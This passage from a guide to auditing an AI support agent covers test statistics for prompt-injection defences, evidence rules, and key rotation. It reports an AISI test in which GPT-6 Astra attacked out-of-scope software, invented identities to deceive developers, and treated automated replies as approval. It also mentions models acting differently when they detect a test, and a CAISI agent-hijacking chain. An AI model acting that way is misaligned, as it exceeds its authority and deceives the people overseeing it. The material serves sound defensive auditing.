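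The gap between failure rates under fixed and adaptive attacks also depends on which cases researchers choose. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low failure rates on 420 fixed cases failed up to 50% of the time under adaptive attack. The 50% figure comes from only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, so part of the rise is due to the choice of cases rather than the attacker adapting.

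Some defences hold against attackers that adapt. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements for protecting secrets against an AI attacker that learned from its failures. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A check in ordinary application code, which inspected each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of 0.02% on the failure rate, but this is too optimistic because the attacks built on one another and so were not independent. A better reason for confidence is that the check runs however the attack is worded, although an attacker may still find a form of the secret that it does not recognise.

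An adaptive attack can also fail because the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (2026) describes an automated attack on a new defence that received no signal about which attempts came closer to working, so it could not learn from them. The paper therefore does not report the failed runs as evidence of robustness. An auditor can check for this problem by first running the same attack against a copy of the agent with the filter switched off. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the filter is very little evidence that the filter works.

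An auditor should not count each step of an adaptive attack as a separate test. *Cortex* treats a multi-step attack as one trial with its own fixed budget. Suppose 20 testers each spend a day and 50 messages trying to get a refund out of the support agent, and all of them fail. The auditor has 20 trials, not 1,000, and the upper bound on the success rate is about 14% per day-long campaign. That bound is valid but not very useful, so the finding will be clearer if it states how many people tried, for how long, with what knowledge and feedback, and that none succeeded.

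### Errors in the measurement

A person or program has to judge whether the control failed in each test. If this grader misses a fraction m of real failures, the auditor sees only 1 − m of them and has to divide the bound by 1 − m. Missing 10% of failures raises a bound of 1% to about 1.1%, and missing half raises it to 2%. These corrections are small, but they assume that the grader misses failures at random. If it overlooks every refund that the agent pays in two instalments, the tests provide no evidence about that kind of failure, and correcting the average won't help.

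Auditors also need evidence of how often the grader misses failures, and the zero-failure formula works here too. Alt compared a language model's grades with a human's on 50 answers and found agreement on 48. The 50 included 33 answers to hazardous or similar tasks that the model had graded safe, and the human agreed with all 33. So, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 9% of such "safe" grades are wrong. The retailer's auditor could measure the miss rate directly by giving the grader 30 conversations in which the agent did pay an improper refund. If the grader catches all 30, its miss rate on failures of that kind is below about 9.5%, again with 95% confidence.

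For refunds, the auditor can avoid most of the problem by checking the test payment account instead of asking a language model to judge the conversation. Where only a model can grade the result, a person should check a sample. Nasr and colleagues found automated graders unreliable, partly because the text of an attack can fool the grader as well as the agent. They checked all their successful attacks by hand.

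The definition of a failure matters as much as the grader's accuracy. In most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. The more robust models took the action in 1% to 3% of cases and met the other conditions in 24% to 46% of those. The retailer loses £90 whether or not the agent mentions the refund, so an auditor who used the published success rates would understate the risk by a factor of two or more.

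A test that never ran does not count as a pass. If 20 of the 300 conversations time out before the agent has read the ticket, the auditor has 280 clean tests, and the bound is 1.06%. *PACE* reports technical failures as a separate rate and removes a result from its main table when more than 5% of the runs used to calculate it failed for technical reasons.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. If they do, a run without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only under test conditions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead for this reason. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which the effect of detecting a test varied in size and direction between models. Models often suspected a test when early versions of Alt's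 robot tests presented a hazard immediately, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before each hazardous one. The retailer's planted tickets should likewise look like ordinary complaints about kettles, including the spelling mistakes.

### A test plan for each target level

No standard discussed here sets a number of tests for each AISVS level. The following table gives proposed numbers for a control that depends on a model or filter and protects money or personal data. The numbers apply to each harmful action separately.

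| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate to rule out, per attempt | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Different planted instructions, with no failures | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| Repeated runs | None | 30 instructions, 25 times each | 300 instructions, 25 times each |
| Adaptive attack | Half a day by the auditor | One week by a tester who matches the assumed attacker | Several weeks by independent testers who know how the filter works |
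| Check on the grader | A person reads every result | 30 known failures, all caught | 59 known failures, all caught |

The repeated runs are meant to find instructions that work only occasionally, and they do not count towards the totals in the row above. Computing time is rarely the obstacle, since 2,995 tests at ten seconds each take a little over eight hours. Writing 2,995 instructions that differ in more than wording could take weeks, and an auditor who cannot do it should report a weaker bound instead of adding reworded copies. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be automated and reproducible wherever feasible. That is easier for the fixed tests, which the company can rerun after every change to the prompt or filter, than for a week of people inventing attacks.

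It makes sense to start with the adaptive attack, since a good tester will probably find a weakness in a weak filter long before the 2,995th instruction in the large fixed set. If the attack succeeds, the fixed set is redundant and testing can stop. The fixed set is more useful when the tester fails, because it gives a rate that the auditor can compare with the rate after the next model change.

A small shop aiming for Level 1 may still rely on the filter alone to protect its refunds. In that case, its auditor should use the Level 2 column for that filter or ask the shop to enforce a refund limit in code, which takes far fewer tests to check.

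## Which evidence should be rejected or discounted?

Before weighing an item of evidence, the auditor has to decide whether it counts at all. For example, if engineers ran three hundred tests on a copy of a support agent with a stricter filter than the live version, and the tests found no problems, those results are no evidence about the live agent.

An auditor *rejects* an item of evidence by giving it no weight for a particular claim, and *discounts* it by giving it less weight than it would have if nothing were wrong with it. In terms of Bayes' rule, a rejected item has a likelihood ratio of 1, and discounting moves the ratio closer to 1. An item rejected for one claim may be good evidence for another. For example, the 300 tests are still evidence about the copy. Rejecting favourable evidence does not refute a claim, though it often leaves the claim undetermined.

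### Checks for each item

Six questions are enough to find most of the problems. Asking them in the order below makes sense because there is no point in finding out who could have edited a log that comes from the wrong system.

| Question | Reject the item if | Discount the item if |
|---|---|---|
| Does it concern this claim? | It bears only on a different claim | It covers part of the claim |
| Does it concern this system and configuration? | It describes another system, or settings that differ in a way that affects the control | Some settings differ, but probably not in a way that matters |
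| Who made it, and could they have altered it? | Nobody can trace it to a source, or there is good reason to think someone altered it | The company made it and could have edited it, but nothing suggests that it did |
| Is it complete? | The missing part could reverse the conclusion | The missing part could only change a detail |
| Is it final? | It is a draft offered as proof of a rule | The company approved it only recently |
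| Is it current? | Something that affects the control has changed since | It is old, but the auditor knows of no relevant change |

GCSB tells auditors to accept only information they can verify, and warns that evidence from inside an organisation is easier to present selectively than evidence from outside. That is a reason to discount internal records but not to reject them all, since nearly everything an auditor can learn about the retailer's refunds comes from the retailer.

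The retailer's auditor receives four items that look better than they are. The details are illustrative.

An engineer emails a screenshot of a settings page that reads "Refund approval: on". To make it fit, she has cropped out the web address, the date and the row that gives the amount. The auditor can't tell whether it shows the live tool or the test copy, or whether approval starts at £100 or £10,000. Either missing fact could reverse the conclusion, so the auditor rejects the screenshot as evidence for the refund claim, without suggesting that the engineer was dishonest. If she had cropped out only her browser's bookmarks, the auditor would still accept the screenshot but discount it slightly because the company made it.

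The retailer also sends an access policy marked "draft", with no approval date, as proof that it requires customers' tickets to stay separate. Staff have no duty to follow a draft, and anyone may still rewrite it, so the auditor rejects it as proof of a rule. If a manager approved the policy the day before the audit, it would show only what the company has required since that day.

The auditor asks for 59 of last quarter's 4,000 address changes, to see whether each customer received a confirmation. The support manager picks the 59 records, and all of them show a confirmation. But even if 1,000 of the changes had no confirmation, the manager could easily have found 59 that did. A random sample of 59 would almost certainly have included at least one without a confirmation. The auditor therefore accepts the manager's selection as evidence that the company sometimes sends confirmations, but rejects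 it as evidence of how often the company fails to send them.

The retailer offers the last item, a certificate from the language model provider, as proof that it replaces the agent's keys every 90 days. The auditor rejects the certificate for this claim because the retailer issues the keys that the agent uses for the refund tool, and the provider has no control over them. The certificate may well show that the provider manages its own keys properly. The auditor can also still use it for a claim about how the provider stores conversations, if the certificate's scope and dates cover that service.

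The auditor should apply the checks in the same way to favourable and unfavourable evidence, because otherwise they could be used to dismiss bad news. Some defects, however, weaken unfavourable evidence less. If one of the manager's 59 hand-picked records had no confirmation, the selection would make that record more convincing, because the manager had good reason to leave it out. An old log showing an unapproved £240 refund still proves that the control failed on that date, even if the log is too old to support a claim about today.

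### Evidence rules for US defence contractors

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) turns some of these checks into rules. The US Department of Defense uses it to verify that contractors protect sensitive government information. Level 2 assessors follow the 2018 edition of the NIST procedures, which Ross and Pillitteri later updated.

The Department of Defense's *CMMC Assessment Guide Level 2* (2024) requires evidence in final form. It rules out drafts, working papers, and unofficial or unapproved policies, because drafts are not yet official and may still change. This rule works well for policies and plans but less well for raw records such as logs, which nobody approves. An auditor who applied it mechanically might prefer a signed monthly summary to the log it summarizes, although the log is better evidence. For a log, the auditor can instead check whether anyone can still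 change the entries.

A final document is rarely enough by itself under CMMC, because the CMMC guide says most of the individual statements within a requirement are likely to need testing. A contractor that fails one of these statements fails the whole requirement. But the guide lets assessors judge when evidence is "sufficient and adequate", so two assessors can still disagree about the same file.

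Under the guide, a contractor can meet a requirement through an outside provider if there is adequate evidence that the provider does what the requirement asks. By that standard, the model provider's certificate would count as evidence for the work the provider does, but the retailer would still need its own evidence about the agent's keys.

A requirement recorded as "met" in a CMMC result may still have faults. Assessors must record a requirement as met when the contractor has a temporary deficiency but is dealing with it under a proper plan, with reviews, milestones and progress. They must do the same for equipment that cannot feasibly comply, such as some medical devices and test equipment, if the contractor describes the exception in its security plan. These rules are sensible for deciding who may hold contracts, since otherwise one late software patch could disqualify a careful company.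 But an auditor who relies on a supplier's CMMC status as evidence for a specific claim has to ask which deficiencies were open at the time.

CMMC also has a way to detect later tampering. OMB.report's *CMMC Level 2 Certification Assessments*, a copy of one of the programme's documents, mentions a guide to *hashing* the files that assessors archive. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. Matching codes a year later show that nobody has altered the archived file, but they don't show that its contents were true when the company handed it over.

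### Four errors of scope

Evidence can pass every check for a narrow claim and still mislead a reader who applies it more widely. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, in which the auditor treats part of a system or company as if it were enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways auditors of frontier AI developers can make this error, all of which can also occur in an audit of a household-appliance retailer.

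In *portfolio blindness*, the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. A frontier developer may run preview versions for partners, customised models for clients, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Suppose the retailer also has a staff version of its agent, which can read every customer's tickets. The auditor's results for the public agent are correct but do not cover the staff version. An instruction planted in a support ticket could reach both agents because they search the same document store.

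*Configuration drift* occurs when the model stays the same but the settings around it change. Among these settings, Brundage and colleagues list system prompts, filters, document sources, tools, memory, monitoring thresholds and the rules that route requests between models. The auditor errs by treating a test configuration as a stand-in for the live one without showing that they match and will continue to match. If the retailer's engineers relax the filter in July because it blocks genuine complaints, June's test results may be too favourable, even though the model's version number has not changed.

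The third error is to assume that a system is safe because each of its parts is safe. Suppose the refund tool pays only when the courier has no record of delivery to the customer's original address, and the address tool changes an address only for the customer who placed the order. Each tool passes its own tests, but a customer could still redirect a parcel to a friend's house, then claim a refund because it never reached the original address.

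A fault that looks harmless on its own can become serious when combined with others. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US government's testers, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI found two vulnerabilities and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them because of other protections in the design. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. An auditor who had tested the conventional software and the model separately might have passed both.

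The fourth error, *boundary mismatch*, is judging a company's security by its product. A developer may protect its public interface well while leaving its training systems or model weights exposed. A thief who has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model without the company's filters. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. The retailer has no weights to lose, but if it keeps the agent's system prompt on a shared drive that a former contractor can still edit, the contractor can change the agent's instructions without using the chat window.

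Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole. That is reasonable for a developer whose models could cause large-scale harm, but it would expand an audit of one support agent to everything the retailer does. The retailer's auditor can usually narrow the claim to fit the evidence and state which other agents, routes and stores the audit did not cover. Narrowing the claim fails when the part left out can defeat the control. A claim that the agent resists attacks through the chat window may be true, but it would reassure few customers who knew about the contractor.

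### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much a result can depend on the configuration. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a *supply-chain attack*, the attacker reaches the victim by tampering with software the victim uses.

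Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release with its cyber classifiers, the filters designed to block such attacks, switched off. During a simulated security test, the model attacked out-of-scope software. It invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack in this test and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, but the rate for GPT-6 Astra was 29.2%. AISI then changed the instructions to limit the test to a list of local systems, but the model still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

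AISI has good reason to test without classifiers. In its account of a July test, it explains that it disables them to find out what a model can do. That test also gave models access to the open internet, and AISI adds that this combination of conditions does not reflect how developers release the models to the public. The September result is strong evidence for some claims but very weak evidence for others.

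| Claim | What the September test contributes |
|---|---|
| Without its classifiers, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacks targets that are out of scope | Strong support within a simulation, where one confirmed attack would be enough |
| It does this more often than GPT-5.6 Sol | Support for the tested scenarios |
| It would do this outside a simulation | Some support; AISI considers it possible, but the test gives no rate |
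| The released product does this in 29.2% of tasks | None, because the safeguards and the tasks differ |
| The released product's safeguards prevent it | None, because the relevant filters were off |

This evidence doesn't settle the last claim. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour, but that doesn't show that they do. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also tightened the isolation and monitoring of Astra's tool-use sessions. An auditor of a product built on Astra would have to find out which of these protections apply to that product and test them there.

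AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, because the model may have behaved differently after spotting signs that its environment was simulated. It could have been more reckless because nothing was at stake, or more careful because it suspected a test, so the auditor can't tell whether to adjust the 29.2% rate up or down. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model proposed the out-of-scope attack after a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the rate might be lower for a task that starts afresh.

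OpenAI's own results seem to show the opposite. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was less prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security rules across the company's alignment evaluations as a whole. Both findings can be true, because a model can do better on average and worse in one kind of situation. An auditor should prefer whichever test is closer to the claim. For a company that wants an agent to find weaknesses in its software, AISI's scenario is probably closer than OpenAI's average.

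The AISI test is also worth considering, even though the classifiers were off. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Cyber classifiers are designed to detect hacking, so they might not flag an agent that misreads an automated message as approval for a £500 refund. If the retailer's agent ran on the same model and decided for itself whether a refund had approval, the AISI result would give the auditor a good reason to test for that mistake, but only the new test would be evidence about the retailer's control.

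A later AISI test shows why a result from a faulty set-up may need to be discounted instead of rejected. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, again without safeguards, broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. AISI disclosed that a misconfigured router had let the agent reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models could have got in through the intended route, but good evidence of what they could do against the inner systems. The network also had no security staff watching it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the results do not show that a model could evade a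 capable security team.

### When evidence expires

Good evidence about the right configuration can still go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to come with *validity conditions*, which state what must stay the same for the conclusion to hold.

Many schemes use a fixed age limit instead. GCSB says the certificate for a site's physical security should be less than three years old at the time of the audit. CMMC lets a contractor choose the interval between repeats of a "periodic" task, up to one year. An age limit is easy to apply and works well for things that change slowly, such as walls and locks. It works poorly for a language model, because the provider might replace the model a week after the test or leave it unchanged for ten months.

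When deciding whether to discount evidence, an auditor should consider what has changed since collecting it and whether that change could affect the control. For the support agent, the answer depends on where each control is implemented.

| Change | Evidence that no longer supports a claim about today | Evidence that usually still does |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | Tests of planted instructions; tests of what the agent reveals or refuses | Tests of the £100 limit, if the refund tool's code enforces it |
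| Engineers rewrite the system prompt | The same tests of the agent's behaviour | Tests of the database rule that separates customers' tickets |
| Engineers add a tool | The list of routes to a payment; tests of how the tools work in combination | Tests of the limit inside the existing refund tool |
| Engineers alter the filter | The filter's failure rate; tests of planted instructions with the filter on | Key-replacement records |
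| Engineers change the refund tool's code | The code review and the refused £500 request | The approval policy |
| The company imports old tickets | The count of tickets with no account number | Tests of the approval queue |

These changes don't affect what a record shows about its own period. If the refund tool changes in July, the April approval log still shows what happened in April.

Validity conditions have to be specific enough for someone to tell when they have failed. Brundage and colleagues ask for the model version, the safety configuration and the way the system reaches its users, with clear criteria for what counts as a material change. "Valid while the system remains substantially unchanged" would leave the retailer and its customers to argue about "substantially". The auditor could instead write these two conditions, which are illustrative:

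> The conclusion about the refund limit applies to refund tool version 4.2 and the live settings recorded on 12 June. It lapses after one year, or sooner if anyone changes the tool's code, the £100 limit, or the ways the company can make a payment. A new model or system prompt does not affect it.

> This conclusion about planted instructions applies to the model version, system prompt, filter settings and four tools recorded on 12 June. It lapses after three months, or sooner if any of these changes or the agent begins to search a new source of documents.

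The refund condition can last longer because the control depends on a few lines of code. The other condition has a three-month limit because attackers may learn new methods even while the system stays the same. The limit also gives some protection if the provider changes the model without telling anyone. Neither period comes from a standard, and the auditor has to justify both.

Strict conditions can be impractical. If every edit to the system prompt cancels a conclusion, even correcting a spelling mistake in the greeting will cancel it. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should avoid overreacting to changes, but they also admit that nobody agrees yet on which changes to an AI system should trigger a new assessment. The retailer could agree in advance that a small edit requires only rerunning the fixed set of planted instructions. A clean rerun would show that the edit had not made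 the agent fail against those instructions. It would not replace the week in which a tester invented new attacks, so the retailer should repeat both after a new model version.

Someone also has to notice the change. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change, with continuous automated monitoring of the fastest-changing parts, a review after each major event, and an occasional deep assessment of slow-moving matters such as governance. When a material change occurs, the certificate should be flagged or downgraded until someone has reviewed it. The retailer could have a program compare the live settings with the recorded ones every night and alert the auditor to any difference. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) likewise says that the scheme lets the department confirm that a contractor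 is maintaining its status throughout the contract.

Suppliers' documents change too. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its description of the model's tests and risks, on 3 September and amended it six days later. The amendment added detail on how the company tested the model's behaviour and a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A copy saved on 4 September lacks that warning, so a finding that cites the card should give the date of the version used.

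### Fabricated evidence

The checks so far deal mostly with genuine evidence used for the wrong purpose, but evidence can also be false. An engineer might write minutes for an access review that never took place, or a manager might add approvals to a log after the auditor asks to see it.

Allegations against Delve, which sells compliance automation software, show what could follow if this happened on a large scale. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports and for certificates under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The whistleblower also claimed that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the accusations included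 identical audit reports for different clients. Delve has publicly disputed the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Several clients have announced that they are switching suppliers, but this may be a precaution and does not show that the allegations are true.

Delve's explanation raises a real difficulty, because honest auditors do reuse wording. Two reports with the same paragraphs on password policy are therefore weak evidence of fabrication. Identical test results would be much stronger evidence, as would a description of a system that the client doesn't have, or a test dated before the client installed the control. The retailer's auditor can look for signs like these in any supplier's report. IANS warns that companies may be liable if they relied on certificates that turn out to be flawed, so the retailer has its own reason to check.

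Generative AI makes false records easier to produce. A language model can write a year of plausible meeting minutes in a few minutes, complete with absences and disagreements. The auditor should not treat AI-written text as false for that reason alone. If a model drafts the retailer's access policy and a manager reads, corrects and approves it, the policy is genuine. Minutes of a meeting that never happened are false whether a person or a model wrote them. The auditor therefore needs to establish whether the recorded event took place, and the quality of the writing is poor evidence of that. AI tools that the auditor uses to summarise evidence may also add details that are not in it.

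Events usually leave traces in more than one place. If an employee approved a £500 refund on 3 March, the payment provider should have a record of the payment, the staff rota should show the employee at work, and the customer's account should contain the complaint. Somebody who forges the approval has to make it match all three records, including the payment provider's, which the retailer does not control.

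Signs of human review need the same care. In AISI's September test, GPT-6 Astra used invented people to mislead developers about the safety of code. Although the test was a simulation, it means a comment reading "reviewed, looks fine" is weak evidence of a review unless the auditor can connect the account that posted it to a real person. If the support agent could write to its own approval log, an entry there would not even show that a human was involved.

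An auditor who finds a fabricated item rejects it and also has reason to doubt everything else from the same person or system, including items that passed earlier checks. The claim that the item was meant to support may still be true, because a company can have a working control, lose the records, and invent replacements. If a manager fabricated the item and every other record of approvals came from that manager, the claim becomes undetermined. A £500 request that the auditor made without the manager's help still counts as much as before.

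Most audits are not designed to uncover deliberate deception, and Brundage and colleagues reserve that task for their highest assurance levels. There they recommend random sampling of logs, comparison of public and private documents, and protected channels for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, that is, to assume the missing evidence would have been unfavourable. The retailer's auditor can do some of this, such as choosing log entries at random. An adverse inference needs more caution in a small company, where a log may be missing only because somebody set the storage limit too low.

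## What further proof should be asked for when evidence falls short?

After the retailer's auditor rejects the cropped screenshot and the draft policy, too little evidence may remain for a verdict. The auditor can record the claim as undetermined or ask the company for more evidence. More evidence helps only if it could change the verdict, and companies often answer a vague request with another copy of the policy.

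### Why undetermined needs its own verdict

Ross and Pillitteri use the label "other than satisfied" for both a possible fault and a lack of information, and confusing the two can be expensive. A manager who sees only that label might pay for a new approval step when the company needed to keep its refund logs longer, and the company would still have no logs at the next audit.

It also helps to record why the evidence is missing. The company may never have kept it or may have refused to hand it over, a test may have been too dangerous, or the auditor may have run out of time. A missing log can also refute a different claim. If the retailer's policy is to keep refund logs for a year, deleting them after six weeks breaks that policy, but the claim about approvals stays undetermined.

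The Common Criteria give evaluators three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. Every verdict starts as inconclusive and stays that way until the evaluator has done enough work to assign a pass or fail. The product passes overall only if every individual verdict is a pass. One inconclusive verdict therefore blocks a certificate, even if no one has concluded that the product is defective. The support agent's audit, by contrast, has a fixed end date, so a claim may remain "undetermined" until the next audit.

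Financial auditors call a lack of sufficient evidence a *scope limitation*. If the missing evidence could hide a material error in one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a *qualified opinion*, which says that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of that gap. If the effects could be material and pervasive, the auditor gives a *disclaimer of opinion*, which states that the auditor has no opinion on the accounts. An auditor who has enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are materially and pervasively wrong gives an *adverse opinion*. The last two distinguish missing evidence from error, but auditors also give a qualified opinion when they find an error confined to one part of the accounts, so a reader has to check the explanation to know which it was.

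The idea of a pervasive gap applies well to the support agent. A lost week of approval records affects one or two claims. But if nobody can establish which settings the live agent uses, almost every test result is in doubt, and the auditor may have to decline to give any overall conclusion.

### Should an undetermined control count as failed?

There is a good case for treating a missing log the same as a log that shows a violation. Customers cannot check the agent themselves, and they need protection whether or not anyone is at fault for the missing log. The company also controls most of the evidence. If its March log contained an unapproved £240 refund, and a missing log led to a milder verdict, the company would have an incentive to lose the log.

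The case against counting every gap as a failure is that a missing record is often poor evidence of a broken control. Suppose an audit finds three controls that do not work and 15 that are undetermined (illustrative figures). Reporting 18 failures would make the agent look much worse than the audit has shown it to be, and the engineers could waste days before they reached the three controls that need repair. An auditor could also fail a company by doing too little work, and one who wants to spare a client may start accepting weak evidence to avoid recording a failure.

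Most of this disagreement goes away if the auditor separates the verdict on each requirement from the conclusion about the level. The auditor records the requirement as undetermined and gives the reason, but the company cannot say that its agent meets Level 2 until somebody settles the requirement, just as an inconclusive item blocks a Common Criteria certificate. The retailer then cannot claim Level 2 whether it loses the March log or hands it over. It still has some incentive to lose the log, because "undetermined" looks better to a customer than "refuted". If the auditor has good reason to think that the company is hiding something, the auditor can still draw the adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

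A manager making an immediate decision can be stricter than the report. Until the approval claim is settled, the retailer could sensibly act as if the control had failed and have staff pay all the larger refunds by hand.

### From a gap to a request

Four steps take the auditor from an undetermined claim to a request that could settle it.

1. Name the part of the claim that has no support. "We need more on refunds" could mean anything. "Nothing shows whether the old administration page applied the £100 limit between 1 March and 15 April" tells the company which records to look for.
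2. List evidence that would come out differently if the control worked and if it did not. The auditor writes down what each item would probably look like in both cases, and drops any item where the two descriptions match.
3. Choose the cheapest and safest item that could settle the question. The cost includes the time of the company's staff and any customer data that the auditor would have to see. Reading a log is usually cheaper and safer than testing a live system.
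4. State in advance which result would support the claim, which would refute it and which would leave it open, and set a date for the reply.

The list in the second step should be short. Ross and Pillitteri suggest documents, people and mechanisms to assess for each requirement, but warn against treating them all as required. An auditor who asks for everything they suggest may get 400 files, most of which would look the same whether or not the control worked.

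### Has the retailer replaced the agent's keys?

Under AISVS requirement v1.0-C9.4.3, an auditor verifies that agent identity credentials "rotate on a defined schedule". The auditor first looks up the requirement's level in version 1.0, since a Level 3 requirement would be in the retailer's audit only if the company had chosen to add it. The auditor also compares the planned requests with the evidence suggested for the requirement in OWASP's research wiki.

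*付録 D*, an appendix to an earlier AISVS text in a Japanese edition, lists tamper-evident logs under 9.4.3 and the rotation of agent credentials under 9.4.4. The version matters because an auditor working from that text could collect sound evidence for the wrong requirement.

The details of the retailer's case are illustrative. The agent has five keys, one for each of its four tools and one for the document store. The retailer provides its policy, approved on 14 March, of replacing every key after 30 days. The policy shows that the retailer has defined a schedule, but not that it follows the schedule.

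The policy also changes the audit plan, which assumed a 90-day schedule and called for a year of records. The requirement refers to whatever schedule the company has defined, so the auditor tightens the plan by shortening the interval to 30 days. The company had not adopted this schedule before 14 March, so earlier records cannot show whether it kept to it. The auditor therefore loosens the plan by asking only for records from the 90 days ending on 12 June. The auditor writes down both changes, with the reasons, before seeing any logs.

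The company issued five new keys on the day the policy took effect. Replacements were therefore due by 13 April, 13 May and 12 June, 15 in all. The auditor considers six ways to find out whether they happened:

| Possible evidence | If the company replaced the keys on time | If it did not | Cost and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff training slides on the policy | They mention 30 days | They mention 30 days | A few minutes; no risk |
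| Interview with an engineer | She says that the keys change every month | She may well believe the same | Half an hour; no risk |
| The scheduler's settings | Probably an active job that covers all five keys | The job may be off or omit a key, but it may also look correct and fail each time | 15 minutes; no risk if the auditor only reads them |
| The key store's issue log for 90 days | 15 replacements, none late | At least one is late or missing | About an hour; low risk if the log leaves out the keys themselves |
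| A replacement made on request | It works | It may work too, since the fault could be that nobody does it on time | An hour; might disconnect the agent |
| An attempt to use a retired key | Depends on whether the company also disables old keys | Depends on the same thing | Half a day; needs care on a live system |

The training slides are useless, and the interview is not much better. Only the log could settle the question by itself. But the auditor asks for the scheduler's settings first, because they take 15 minutes and show where to look in the log. If the job omits the refund tool's key, the auditor will read that key's log entries first. The settings can't decide the claim either way, because an active job can fail every time, and staff can replace keys by hand while the job is off.

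The settings are still useful after the log arrives. Suppose an engineer replaced all the keys by hand on the right days because she knew about the audit. The log would look perfect, but the settings would show no automatic job, so the auditor would have much less reason to expect the next replacement to happen.

The retailer's scheduler has an active job covering all five keys. The auditor asks for the full issue log, since 15 replacements are few enough to check without sampling. A complete log with no late replacement would support the claim, and one key left in use for more than 30 days would refute it. A gap in the log long enough to hide a missed replacement would leave the claim undetermined. The auditor also decides beforehand to ignore delays under an hour, because a job that starts on time still takes a few minutes to finish.

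Even a complete log lists only the keys that the store issued, so it would miss a sixth key that an engineer might have created by hand two years ago and pasted into a settings file. To check for such keys, the auditor asks for the list of agent keys registered with each tool and with the document store, and compares it with the log. The log also doesn't show whether the agent stopped using an old key when the store issued a new one, so the auditor asks for the tools' access records, which show the key the agent presented on the day after each replacement. In both cases the auditor needs only each key's identifier, since copying the secret part into the audit file would create a new way to steal it.

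The log shows 15 on-time replacements, there is no sixth key, and the agent switched to each new key within minutes. This evidence now supports the claim that the company replaces the agent's keys on schedule for those 90 days.

### Does the old key still work?

The last request in the table concerns the difference between rotating and revoking keys. *Rotation* puts a new key into use, while *revocation* makes a key stop working. A company can rotate its keys without revoking the old ones, in which case every old key still gives access.

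Before the test, the auditor finds out whether the company keeps old keys working for a while after replacing them, as many do so that the agent does not lose its connection. A key that still works an hour after its replacement may therefore be within the rules. Once any overlap has ended, an engineer uses the current key to request the status of a test refund from the refund tool, then repeats the request with the retired key while the auditor watches. Neither request can move money. The first shows that the tool is responding, since a network fault could otherwise be mistaken for a refusal.

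If the company has already destroyed its copy of the retired key, the engineer can create a test agent with its own key, replace that key and check that the old one no longer works. WSO2's *Agent credentials*, the documentation for a commercial identity product, describes the authentication failures that an agent's old secret causes once someone generates a new one. The documentation is evidence of how the product should behave, so a retailer using the product would still have to run the test.

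In this example, the refund tool accepts the retired key. Its list of keys marks the key as inactive, but the tool stores any key it has accepted before and never rechecks it, so reading the list would not have revealed that the key still works.

It is unclear whether the retailer fails v1.0-C9.4.3, which mentions rotation and a schedule but not revocation. In the earlier text, *付録 D* lists "rotation and rapid revocation" as a single control, so the drafters had considered the two together. This gives some support to reading the released requirement narrowly, as excluding revocation, although an editor may have dropped the words for brevity or moved the idea elsewhere.

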